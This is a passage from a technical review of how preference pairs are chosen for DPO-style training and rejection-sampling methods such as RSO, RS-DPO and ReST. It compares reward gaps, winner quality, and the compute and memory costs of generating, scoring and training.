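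To explain this, Xiao and colleagues point out that extreme scores are statistical outliers. They also argue that as the reward gap grows, log σ(gap) levels off and leaves little to learn. But that calculation substitutes the reward model's scores for the implicit gap in the DPO loss. Their training curves support the idea better. Of the six kinds of pair they tracked, maximum against minimum reached the lowest loss, so the policy learned to separate those answers easily. The loss for maximum against μ + 2σ barely fell.

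Reward-model error is another possible cause, but Xiao and colleagues did not measure it, and it fits only half of the pattern. The maximum worked well as the winner, even though the highest of 400 scores should also belong to an overrated answer fairly often. Perhaps the lowest-scoring answer is often obviously broken, for example by endless repetition, and learning to avoid such failures teaches the model little about writing a good answer. In a normal distribution, the lowest of 60 answers would lie only 2.3σ below the mean, hardly further out than the μ − 2σ answers that worked well. The win rate was 5 points lower with the minimum, so the real minimum may well lie much further out.

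As a remedy, they propose taking the highest-scoring of all the answers as the winner and the lowest-scoring of five random ones as the loser. With this method, all four models improved as the number of answers grew from 5 to 200, except that Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped slightly after 100. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ. In a normal distribution it averages μ − 1.2σ, but judging by the table, the difference matters little.

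The 3-point gain is modest, and chance could account for part of it, because a win rate near 48% on 805 questions has a standard error of up to 1.8 points. Xiao and colleagues also quote a 48.2% win rate from the paper that introduced SimPO, a variant of DPO. That result used ordinary best-vs-worst pairs from five answers, while Xiao and colleagues' method reached 49.1% with 400 answers.

RS-DPO probably avoids the problem because it samples only 16 answers per prompt. The best and worst of 16 are about 3.5 standard deviations apart on average, within the range where best-vs-worst pairing still worked. A developer who sampled several hundred answers per prompt would have reason to cap the reward gap or exclude the lowest-scoring answers.

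### Choosing how far apart to push each pair

Developers can also keep the same pairs and change how far training separates the two responses in each. In DPO, γ partly controls this. For a pair's weight to fall to 0.05, the two log-ratios must differ by 30 at γ = 0.1, but only by 6 at γ = 0.5. The best γ depends on the data. In their work on β-DPO, Wu and colleagues raised γ from 0.1 to 0.5 for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The win rate fell from 43% to 33% with small-gap pairs and rose from 7% to 31% with large-gap pairs. A comparison of gap sizes at a single γ can therefore favour one size only because that γ suits it.

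Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, replace this scale with an explicit target. They write a for an answer's average log-probability per token and define the gap as

(a_w − a_l) / |a_w + a_l|

which always lies between −1 and 1. The pair in the earlier example, with averages of −1.2 and −1.5, has a gap of 0.11. Training pushes each gap towards a target ξ and almost stops once a pair has passed it, so ξ also filters out pairs that the model already separates.

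Before training, Fan and colleagues set ξ to the 95th percentile of the reward gaps in the dataset when a strong reward model labelled the pairs, and to the 99.9th when a weaker one did. With these settings, their method beat ordinary DPO by 5 to 13 points of length-controlled win rate on four combinations of model and dataset. It beat SimPO by 2 to 3 points.

The wrong setting could leave a model worse than it was before training. With strong labels, Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 24.0% before training to 57.5% at the 95th percentile, but fell to 19.2% at the 99.9th and began to repeat itself. Mistral, with weaker labels, did better at the 99.9th percentile (33.2%) than at the 95th (29.3%). A smaller change, from the 90th to the 95th percentile, changed the Llama result by only 1.1 points.

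Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the gaps, calling the two kinds of dataset "low-gap" and "high-gap". But they classify each dataset by the strength of its reward model, and the measured gaps do not match these names. The two Llama datasets both have a median gap of zero, and their 95th percentiles are 0.33 and 0.35. Yet at the 99.9th percentile, Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained well on labels from the weaker reward model, reaching 47.1%, and collapsed on labels from the stronger one. Gap size probably doesn't explain this result. The source of the labels might, although a single unstable run could also be responsible.

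### Whether the winner's quality matters more than the gap

Pairs with a larger reward gap often have a better winning response, so a benefit that researchers attribute to the gap may come from the winner. Pan and colleagues separated the two effects by training the same 8-billion-parameter model on each of six sets of UltraFeedback pairs. A 27-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses.

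| Winner's average score | Average reward gap | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

The win rate rises with the winner's score throughout the table. With identical winners, a wider gap added only 1.4 points to the win rate in one comparison and 0.8 in the other. With gaps of similar size, better winners added 8.7 and 7.1 points. The losers also improved in those last two comparisons, but a separate test always used the worst of five answers as the loser. In that test, using the best answer as the winner instead of the second-worst raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%.

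Pan and colleagues prove that the DPO optimum depends on the ratio of the chosen distribution to the rejected one, which helps to explain why the rejected answer matters less than the chosen one. Once the two distributions differ, making the rejected answers worse mostly changes the ratio for answers that are rarely chosen, and hardly affects the ranking of the good ones.

This finding may apply less strongly to RSO and RS-DPO, because the answers in these datasets came largely from other models. When Pan and colleagues kept the best answers as winners and sampled the losers from the current policy, DPO reached 37.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same winners reached 35.8%, so most of the benefit came from imitating good answers, and an SFT policy has less to gain from imitating its own answers.

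When both answers in a pair come from the model itself, the choice of the rejected answer can matter a great deal. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment with 400 samples, the preferred answer was always the one with the highest reward. Moving the rejected answer's reward from μ + 2σ down to the mean raised the win rate by 20 points, and lowering it by another two standard deviations added less than one point. The smallest gaps in Pan and colleagues' data may already have been wide enough that widening them further would add little.

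### Mediocre winners in RS-DPO

RS-DPO keeps some pairs in which a mediocre answer beats a bad one, and these can still improve a model. Pan and colleagues' model had a win rate of 12.7% before DPO, and training it to prefer the second-worst answers over the worst doubled that rate. But on Open Assistant prompts, training on the same kind of pair lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 74.3% to 66.5%. With the best answers as winners, the score fell only to 72.3%.

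One remedy is to require the winner to score above the mean for its prompt. In the two-prompt example from the background section, RS-DPO at η = 0.85 keeps 16 pairs per prompt. This rule would remove two from each prompt, the pairs in which answers with rewards of 0.5 and 0 beat the answer with −2 (or the equivalent pairs for the hard prompt).

Some recent projects use a fixed minimum score, which is riskier with a Bradley-Terry reward model because its scores are not comparable across prompts. Comparing winners with the mean score for their own prompt avoids this problem, but it does not help when every answer is bad. Those prompts need either scores with a meaningful absolute scale, such as a judge model's ratings, or answers from a better model.

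### Which findings conflict

Whether the worst answer makes a good loser probably depends on the number of candidates. Xiao and colleagues found that it did harm when it was the worst of 60 or more, but not when it was the worst of five. Pan and colleagues also used five candidates. With the best answer as the winner, they got a higher win rate on UltraFeedback when the loser was the worst answer (36.5%) than when it was any of the three in between (33.6% to 34.5%).

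The case for small implicit gaps is also compatible with the poor results for small reward gaps. Xiao and colleagues' small-gap pairs compare two of the best answers from one model, so the difference is slight and the label is unreliable. The UltraFeedback pairs that Qi and colleagues used match the highest-scoring of several answers with the lowest-scoring, so many of them should have a sizeable reward gap even when the implicit gap is small. The label on those pairs is probably right, and the model has not yet learned it. The most useful pairs may therefore combine a large reward gap with a small implicit gap.

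The disagreement between Qi and colleagues and Ko and colleagues is harder to resolve because both use implicit gaps. A small gap can mean that the label is wrong, that the answers are equally good, or that the pair is hard but informative. Noisy labels should make wrong labels more common among small-gap pairs and so favour large gaps. Yet small-gap selection had its biggest lead over random selection on SHP, the only one of the four datasets in the DPO tests with human labels. Model strength may also matter. Ko and colleagues used models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and computed gaps with the model they were training, while Qi and colleagues used an already aligned model. With a weak model, a gap may stay small because the model cannot learn the distinction.

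An experiment could test these explanations by varying the two gaps independently. Researchers would sample answers from one SFT policy, score them, and run a short round of DPO to obtain implicit gaps. They would then build four datasets, one for each combination of large or small reward gaps and large or small implicit gaps, with winners of equal quality. Each run would restart from the SFT policy and use the same number of prompts, pairs and updates, with γ tuned separately. If the guess above is right, the dataset with large reward gaps and small implicit gaps should produce the best model.

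Reversing 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels would show whether noise shifts the advantage towards large implicit gaps. Repeating the runs with a 1-billion and an 8-billion-parameter model would show whether model strength matters. Human raters could also read the lowest-scoring of 200 answers and remove the obviously broken ones. If best-vs-worst pairing then stopped getting worse with more samples, broken answers would be the cause. If it still got worse, the raters' judgements would show whether the reward model had misjudged the remaining answers.

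## What each method costs in generation, scoring and training

Xiao and colleagues gained little from sampling hundreds of answers per prompt, and this sampling can take more compute than any other step. The total compute and memory needed depend on how many answers the model generates, how often the reward model runs, how many examples training uses and how many models must be in memory at once.

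RS-DPO uses less compute than RSO mainly because it generates a quarter as many answers. ReST may generate more answers than either, but it reuses them for several rounds of training. Liu and colleagues found that sampling and scoring short answers added little to the training time. With the long answers that reasoning models write, generation usually takes most of the time.

### Counting answers, reward-model calls and pairs

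If n_c is the number of candidates for a prompt and n_d is the number that RSO selects, Liu and colleagues give the cost per prompt as

n_c generated answers, and n_c − 1 + n_d/2 comparisons

Scoring n_c candidates against a baseline chosen from among them takes n_c − 1 comparisons. The n_d selected answers form n_d/2 pairs, and labelling them takes one more comparison per pair. With 64 candidates and eight selected answers, the total is 63 + 4 = 67 comparisons.

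RS-DPO and ReST use pointwise reward models, so they need one score per answer. RS-DPO needs no further calls to label its pairs, because the higher score decides the winner. For 10,000 prompts, the totals are:

| Method | Answers generated | Reward-model calls | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSO, 64 candidates, 8 selected | 640,000 | 670,000 comparisons | 40,000 pairs |
| RS-DPO, 16 candidates | 160,000 | 160,000 scores | About 12,000 to 62,000 pairs |
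| ReST, 100 candidates, one Grow step | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 scores | All answers above t, in each Improve step |

The RS-DPO range assumes the number of pairs per prompt that Khaki and colleagues got on HH prompts, from η = 0.90 to η = 0.80. The ReST row uses the number of candidates from the German–English experiment. Gulcehre and colleagues sampled 25 translations per sentence for the much larger Chinese–English dataset and 1,000 for their internal one. At those rates, 10,000 prompts would need 250,000 or 10 million answers.

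RSO generates 16 answers for every pair it trains on. On HH prompts, RS-DPO generated 2.6 answers per pair at η = 0.80 and 13 at η = 0.90. A strict threshold can waste most of the sampling. With the weaker reward model and η = 0.90, 12,193 WebGPT prompts gave 3,449 pairs, or one for every 57 answers. Even if each pair came from a different prompt, 72% of the prompts produced none.

A loose threshold keeps more pairs from the same answers, but training on them takes more compute. Khaki and colleagues say that DPO and RS-DPO require the same compute apart from the sampling. This is true per pair, but at η = 0.80 RS-DPO had six times as many pairs as the original HH dataset.

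### Where RS-DPO's saving over RSO comes from

RS-DPO and RSO both generate a fixed number of answers and select among them with simple arithmetic on stored scores, which takes almost no time compared with running a language model. Khaki and colleagues say that RS-DPO needs less compute because it generates a fixed number of answers and compares reward gaps, while RSO uses statistical rejection sampling and tournament ranking. However, the standard version of RSO has no tournament.

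RS-DPO uses less compute than RSO mainly because it generates 16 candidates instead of 64, a quarter as many. Its pointwise reward model also reads less text per call, because it scores one answer at a time instead of two. A pairwise model reads 1.2 times as much text per call with a 400-token prompt and 100-token answers, and 1.8 times as much with a 100-token prompt and 500-token answers. RSO also makes more calls, so its reward model reads about five to eight times as much text in total as RS-DPO's. The four comparisons that label RSO's pairs make up only 6% of its reward-model calls.

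RSO could also use 16 candidates and a pointwise reward model, which would make its generation and scoring cost the same as RS-DPO's. However, keeping eight of 16 answers is much less selective than keeping eight of 64. To keep one answer in eight, RSO would have to select two of the 16, which would give one pair per prompt instead of four. RS-DPO's rule therefore saves money indirectly, by getting more pairs from a small pool.

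### Reusing ReST's scored answers

Gulcehre and colleagues computed the reward of every sampled translation once and stored it, so raising ReST's threshold required no new answers or scores.

Reusing answers across Improve steps saves more time when generating and scoring them takes long relative to training. If generation and scoring take three times as long as one Improve step, four Improve steps on the same answers take 3 + 4 = 7 units of time, while sampling new answers before each step takes 4 × (3 + 1) = 16. If generation and scoring take only a tenth as long as an Improve step, the totals are 4.1 and 4.4.

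Each Improve step is also a full training run. Gulcehre and colleagues trained for 500,000 updates per step and kept the checkpoint with the highest reward, so four steps took two million updates. They compared ReST with PPO only by the number of distinct samples: 16 million for ReST with one Grow step and 24 million for PPO. ReST reached a higher reward with fewer samples, but these figures don't show that it used less computation overall.

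Developers can also reuse stored answers when they tune RSO and RS-DPO. After changing η in RS-DPO, they only need to select pairs and train again, so Khaki and colleagues' seven settings on HH prompts could all use the same 164,800 scored answers. Changing β in RSO also requires labeling any new pairs, which adds at most four comparisons per prompt.

### When generation takes most of the time

Liu and colleagues report that sampling and ranking took less than 10% of the total training time. They explain that RSO samples each prompt once, while training may go through the pairs several times. Many machines can also generate and score answers for different prompts in parallel, and the reward model outputs only one token per comparison.

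That figure probably describes elapsed time rather than total computation. The reward model was about 14 times the size of the smaller policy. The arithmetic needed to read a text is roughly proportional to the model's size, and training on the text takes about three times as much. By this estimate, 67 comparisons per prompt take about 40 times as much arithmetic as one training pass over the prompt's eight selected answers. Scoring would fall below 10% of the total only after about 360 training passes. With the 11-billion-parameter policy, scoring would take about as much arithmetic as three training passes.

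Longer answers increase the share of time spent on generation. A model writes one token at a time, and for each one the hardware has to load the model's weights and its stored record of the preceding text. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies this memory traffic as the main limit on generation speed. Scoring and training are faster because they can process all the tokens of a finished answer together. Liu and colleagues point out that the model can process the prompt once for all 64 candidates. This helps when the prompt is a long forum post and the answer is a short summary, but much less when each answer runs to thousands of tokens.

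Gholipour (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, compared shorter and longer answers to the same prompts. In GRPO training of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, generation took 49% of the time with the shorter answers and 58% with the longer ones. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports higher shares: 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model with a 16,000-token answer limit, and more than 95% with a limit of 32,000 or higher.

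Most other recent measurements fall between these. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports 58% to 71% for generation with a 7-billion-parameter model. In *TAILROLL* (2026), generation took 1,946 of the 3,135 seconds in each training step, or 62%, with a limit of 16,000 tokens. *RollPacker* (2025) reports about 70% for generation, 5% to 13% for computing rewards and 21% to 23% for training with a 14-billion-parameter model.

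These figures come from online reinforcement learning, so they allow only a rough estimate of how generation time compares with training time in RSO and RS-DPO. In *RollPacker*'s experiments, generation took about three times as long as training. If those experiments trained on each answer once, and the time needed to generate and train on an answer stayed the same, generation would take about six times as long as four passes over RSO's pairs, because RSO generates eight answers for each one it selects. For RS-DPO at η = 0.85, generation would take about twice as long as training.

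Offline generation should be somewhat more efficient than this estimate suggests. In synchronous online training, the model can't update until the longest answer in the batch is finished. *EfficientRollout* gives an example in which 99% of the answers were ready within 30 seconds but the last took 123 seconds. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) found that waiting for the slowest worker wasted about half the GPU time in one training run. A developer who generates a whole dataset in advance can start on the next prompt as soon as a machine is free, so this delay occurs only at the end. Even if avoiding the delay halved generation time, generation for RSO would still take three times as long as four passes of training.

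Speculative decoding can also speed up generation. A faster method drafts several tokens, and the main model checks them together. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports that this made generation 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast without a visible change in accuracy during training. The same technique could speed up candidate sampling in RSO, RS-DPO and ReST.

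### Memory compared with PPO

All three methods can load the policy and the reward model at different times. PPO needs both loaded at once because it scores new answers throughout training. Liu and colleagues count four networks for PPO: the policy, the reward model, a reference model and a value model, which predicts future reward. Khaki and colleagues count three, leaving out the value model, which some implementations add to the policy as an extra layer.

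The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take about 14 GB at 16 bits per weight, so three such models need about 42 GB before training stores any gradients or intermediate results. Khaki and colleagues had to compress PPO's models to fit them in memory, even on eight 40 GB GPUs. They say that RS-DPO would work on one or two moderate GPUs, although they used all eight for their experiments.

Liu and colleagues say that RSO needs only the policy network during training. The DPO loss also uses the SFT policy's probabilities, but these never change, so a developer can compute them once and store them. Scoring may then be the step that needs the most memory, because the 11-billion-parameter reward model's weights take up about 22 GB, compared with 1.5 GB for the smaller policy.

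RSO and RS-DPO have a smaller memory advantage over newer online methods. GRPO has no value model, and a program can replace the reward model on problems with checkable answers, so GRPO needs fewer models in memory. RSO and RS-DPO still avoid generating answers during training.

### Giving some prompts more samples

Instead of sampling fewer answers everywhere, developers can sample more where new answers are most useful. Yao and colleagues worked out how to do this for RAFT on mathematics problems. For problem i, let p_i be the share of the model's answers that are correct, g_i the typical size of the training gradient from a correct answer, and n_i the number of samples. With a fixed total number of samples, they minimise an upper bound on the noise in the overall gradient:

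minimise the sum of g_i² / (p_i · n_i), which gives n_i ∝ g_i / √p_i

Harder problems therefore get more samples. But this rule would spend far too much on problems that the model almost never solves, some of which may have the wrong reference answer. Yao and colleagues add a correction, which with their settings gives

n_i ∝ g_i / √(p_i + 0.001 / p_i)

If gradients are equally large, a problem that the model solves 10% of the time gets 2.9 times as many samples as one it solves 90% of the time. As the success rate drops, the number of samples peaks at about 3% and then falls. A problem solved 0.1% of the time gets slightly fewer samples than one solved 90% of the time.

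Yao and colleagues report a two- to fourfold speedup in training updates, which excludes the computation needed to estimate p_i and g_i. In one setting, they generated eight pilot answers per problem for these estimates, then an average of eight more for training. Unless training also uses the pilot answers, this doubles the generation in each round, so halving the number of updates would leave total generation unchanged. With 32 pilot and 32 training answers, a fourfold reduction in updates would still halve total generation.

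Final accuracy across five benchmarks rose from 36.4% with ordinary RAFT++ to 39.6% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but only from 49.06% to 49.13% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) avoids some of this waste by counting the pilot answers towards the 64 it trains on for each prompt. It compares this with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps sampling until it has enough prompts with both good and bad answers. On 64 GPUs, updating the model took about the same time with either method, but a full training step took about 1.5 times as long with DAPO because it generated more answers.

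A similar approach might suit RS-DPO. A developer could generate four answers to each prompt, score them, and generate the other 12 only if the scores differ enough to make a wide reward gap likely. This would have avoided generating many answers in the WebGPT run where at least 72% of prompts supplied no pairs. But the first four answers may miss a rare good one, especially on hard prompts.

### A full account in GPU-hours

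*ReST-RL* includes the time spent sampling before training, which many comparisons leave out. The method first generates 30 answers to each programming problem to choose the problems and partial answers that GRPO starts from. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this sampling took 10 hours. With that time included, 10,000 training steps took 1,752 GPU-hours, compared with 2,080 for ordinary GRPO.

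The ReST-based method was faster than GRPO only later in training. Both took about 50 hours to improve the average benchmark score by 6%, but to reach a 9% improvement, the ReST-based method took 71 hours and GRPO took 207.

A shorter test with Qwen3-8B separates the costs:

| Training | GPU-hours in advance | GPU-hours online | Total GPU-hours | Tokens generated | Answers scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
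| GRPO | 0 | 410 | 410 | 22.4 million | 32,000 |
| Filtered problems only | 96 | 434 | 530 | 78.6 million | 240,000 |
| Filtered problems and partial answers | 96 | 309 | 405 | 80.4 million | 240,000 |

The full method generated 3.6 times as many tokens as GRPO but used about the same amount of compute, and it did better on both coding benchmarks. The initial sampling produced 70% of those tokens in 24% of the GPU-hours, so token counts alone would greatly overstate the compute used. Filtering by itself did not offset the compute used for the initial sampling, because online training then took slightly longer than with ordinary GRPO.

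The method also scored 7.5 times as many answers as GRPO. In this experiment, scoring an answer meant running its code against a set of tests. With a large reward model, the extra scoring could easily take more than the five GPU-hours the full method saved.
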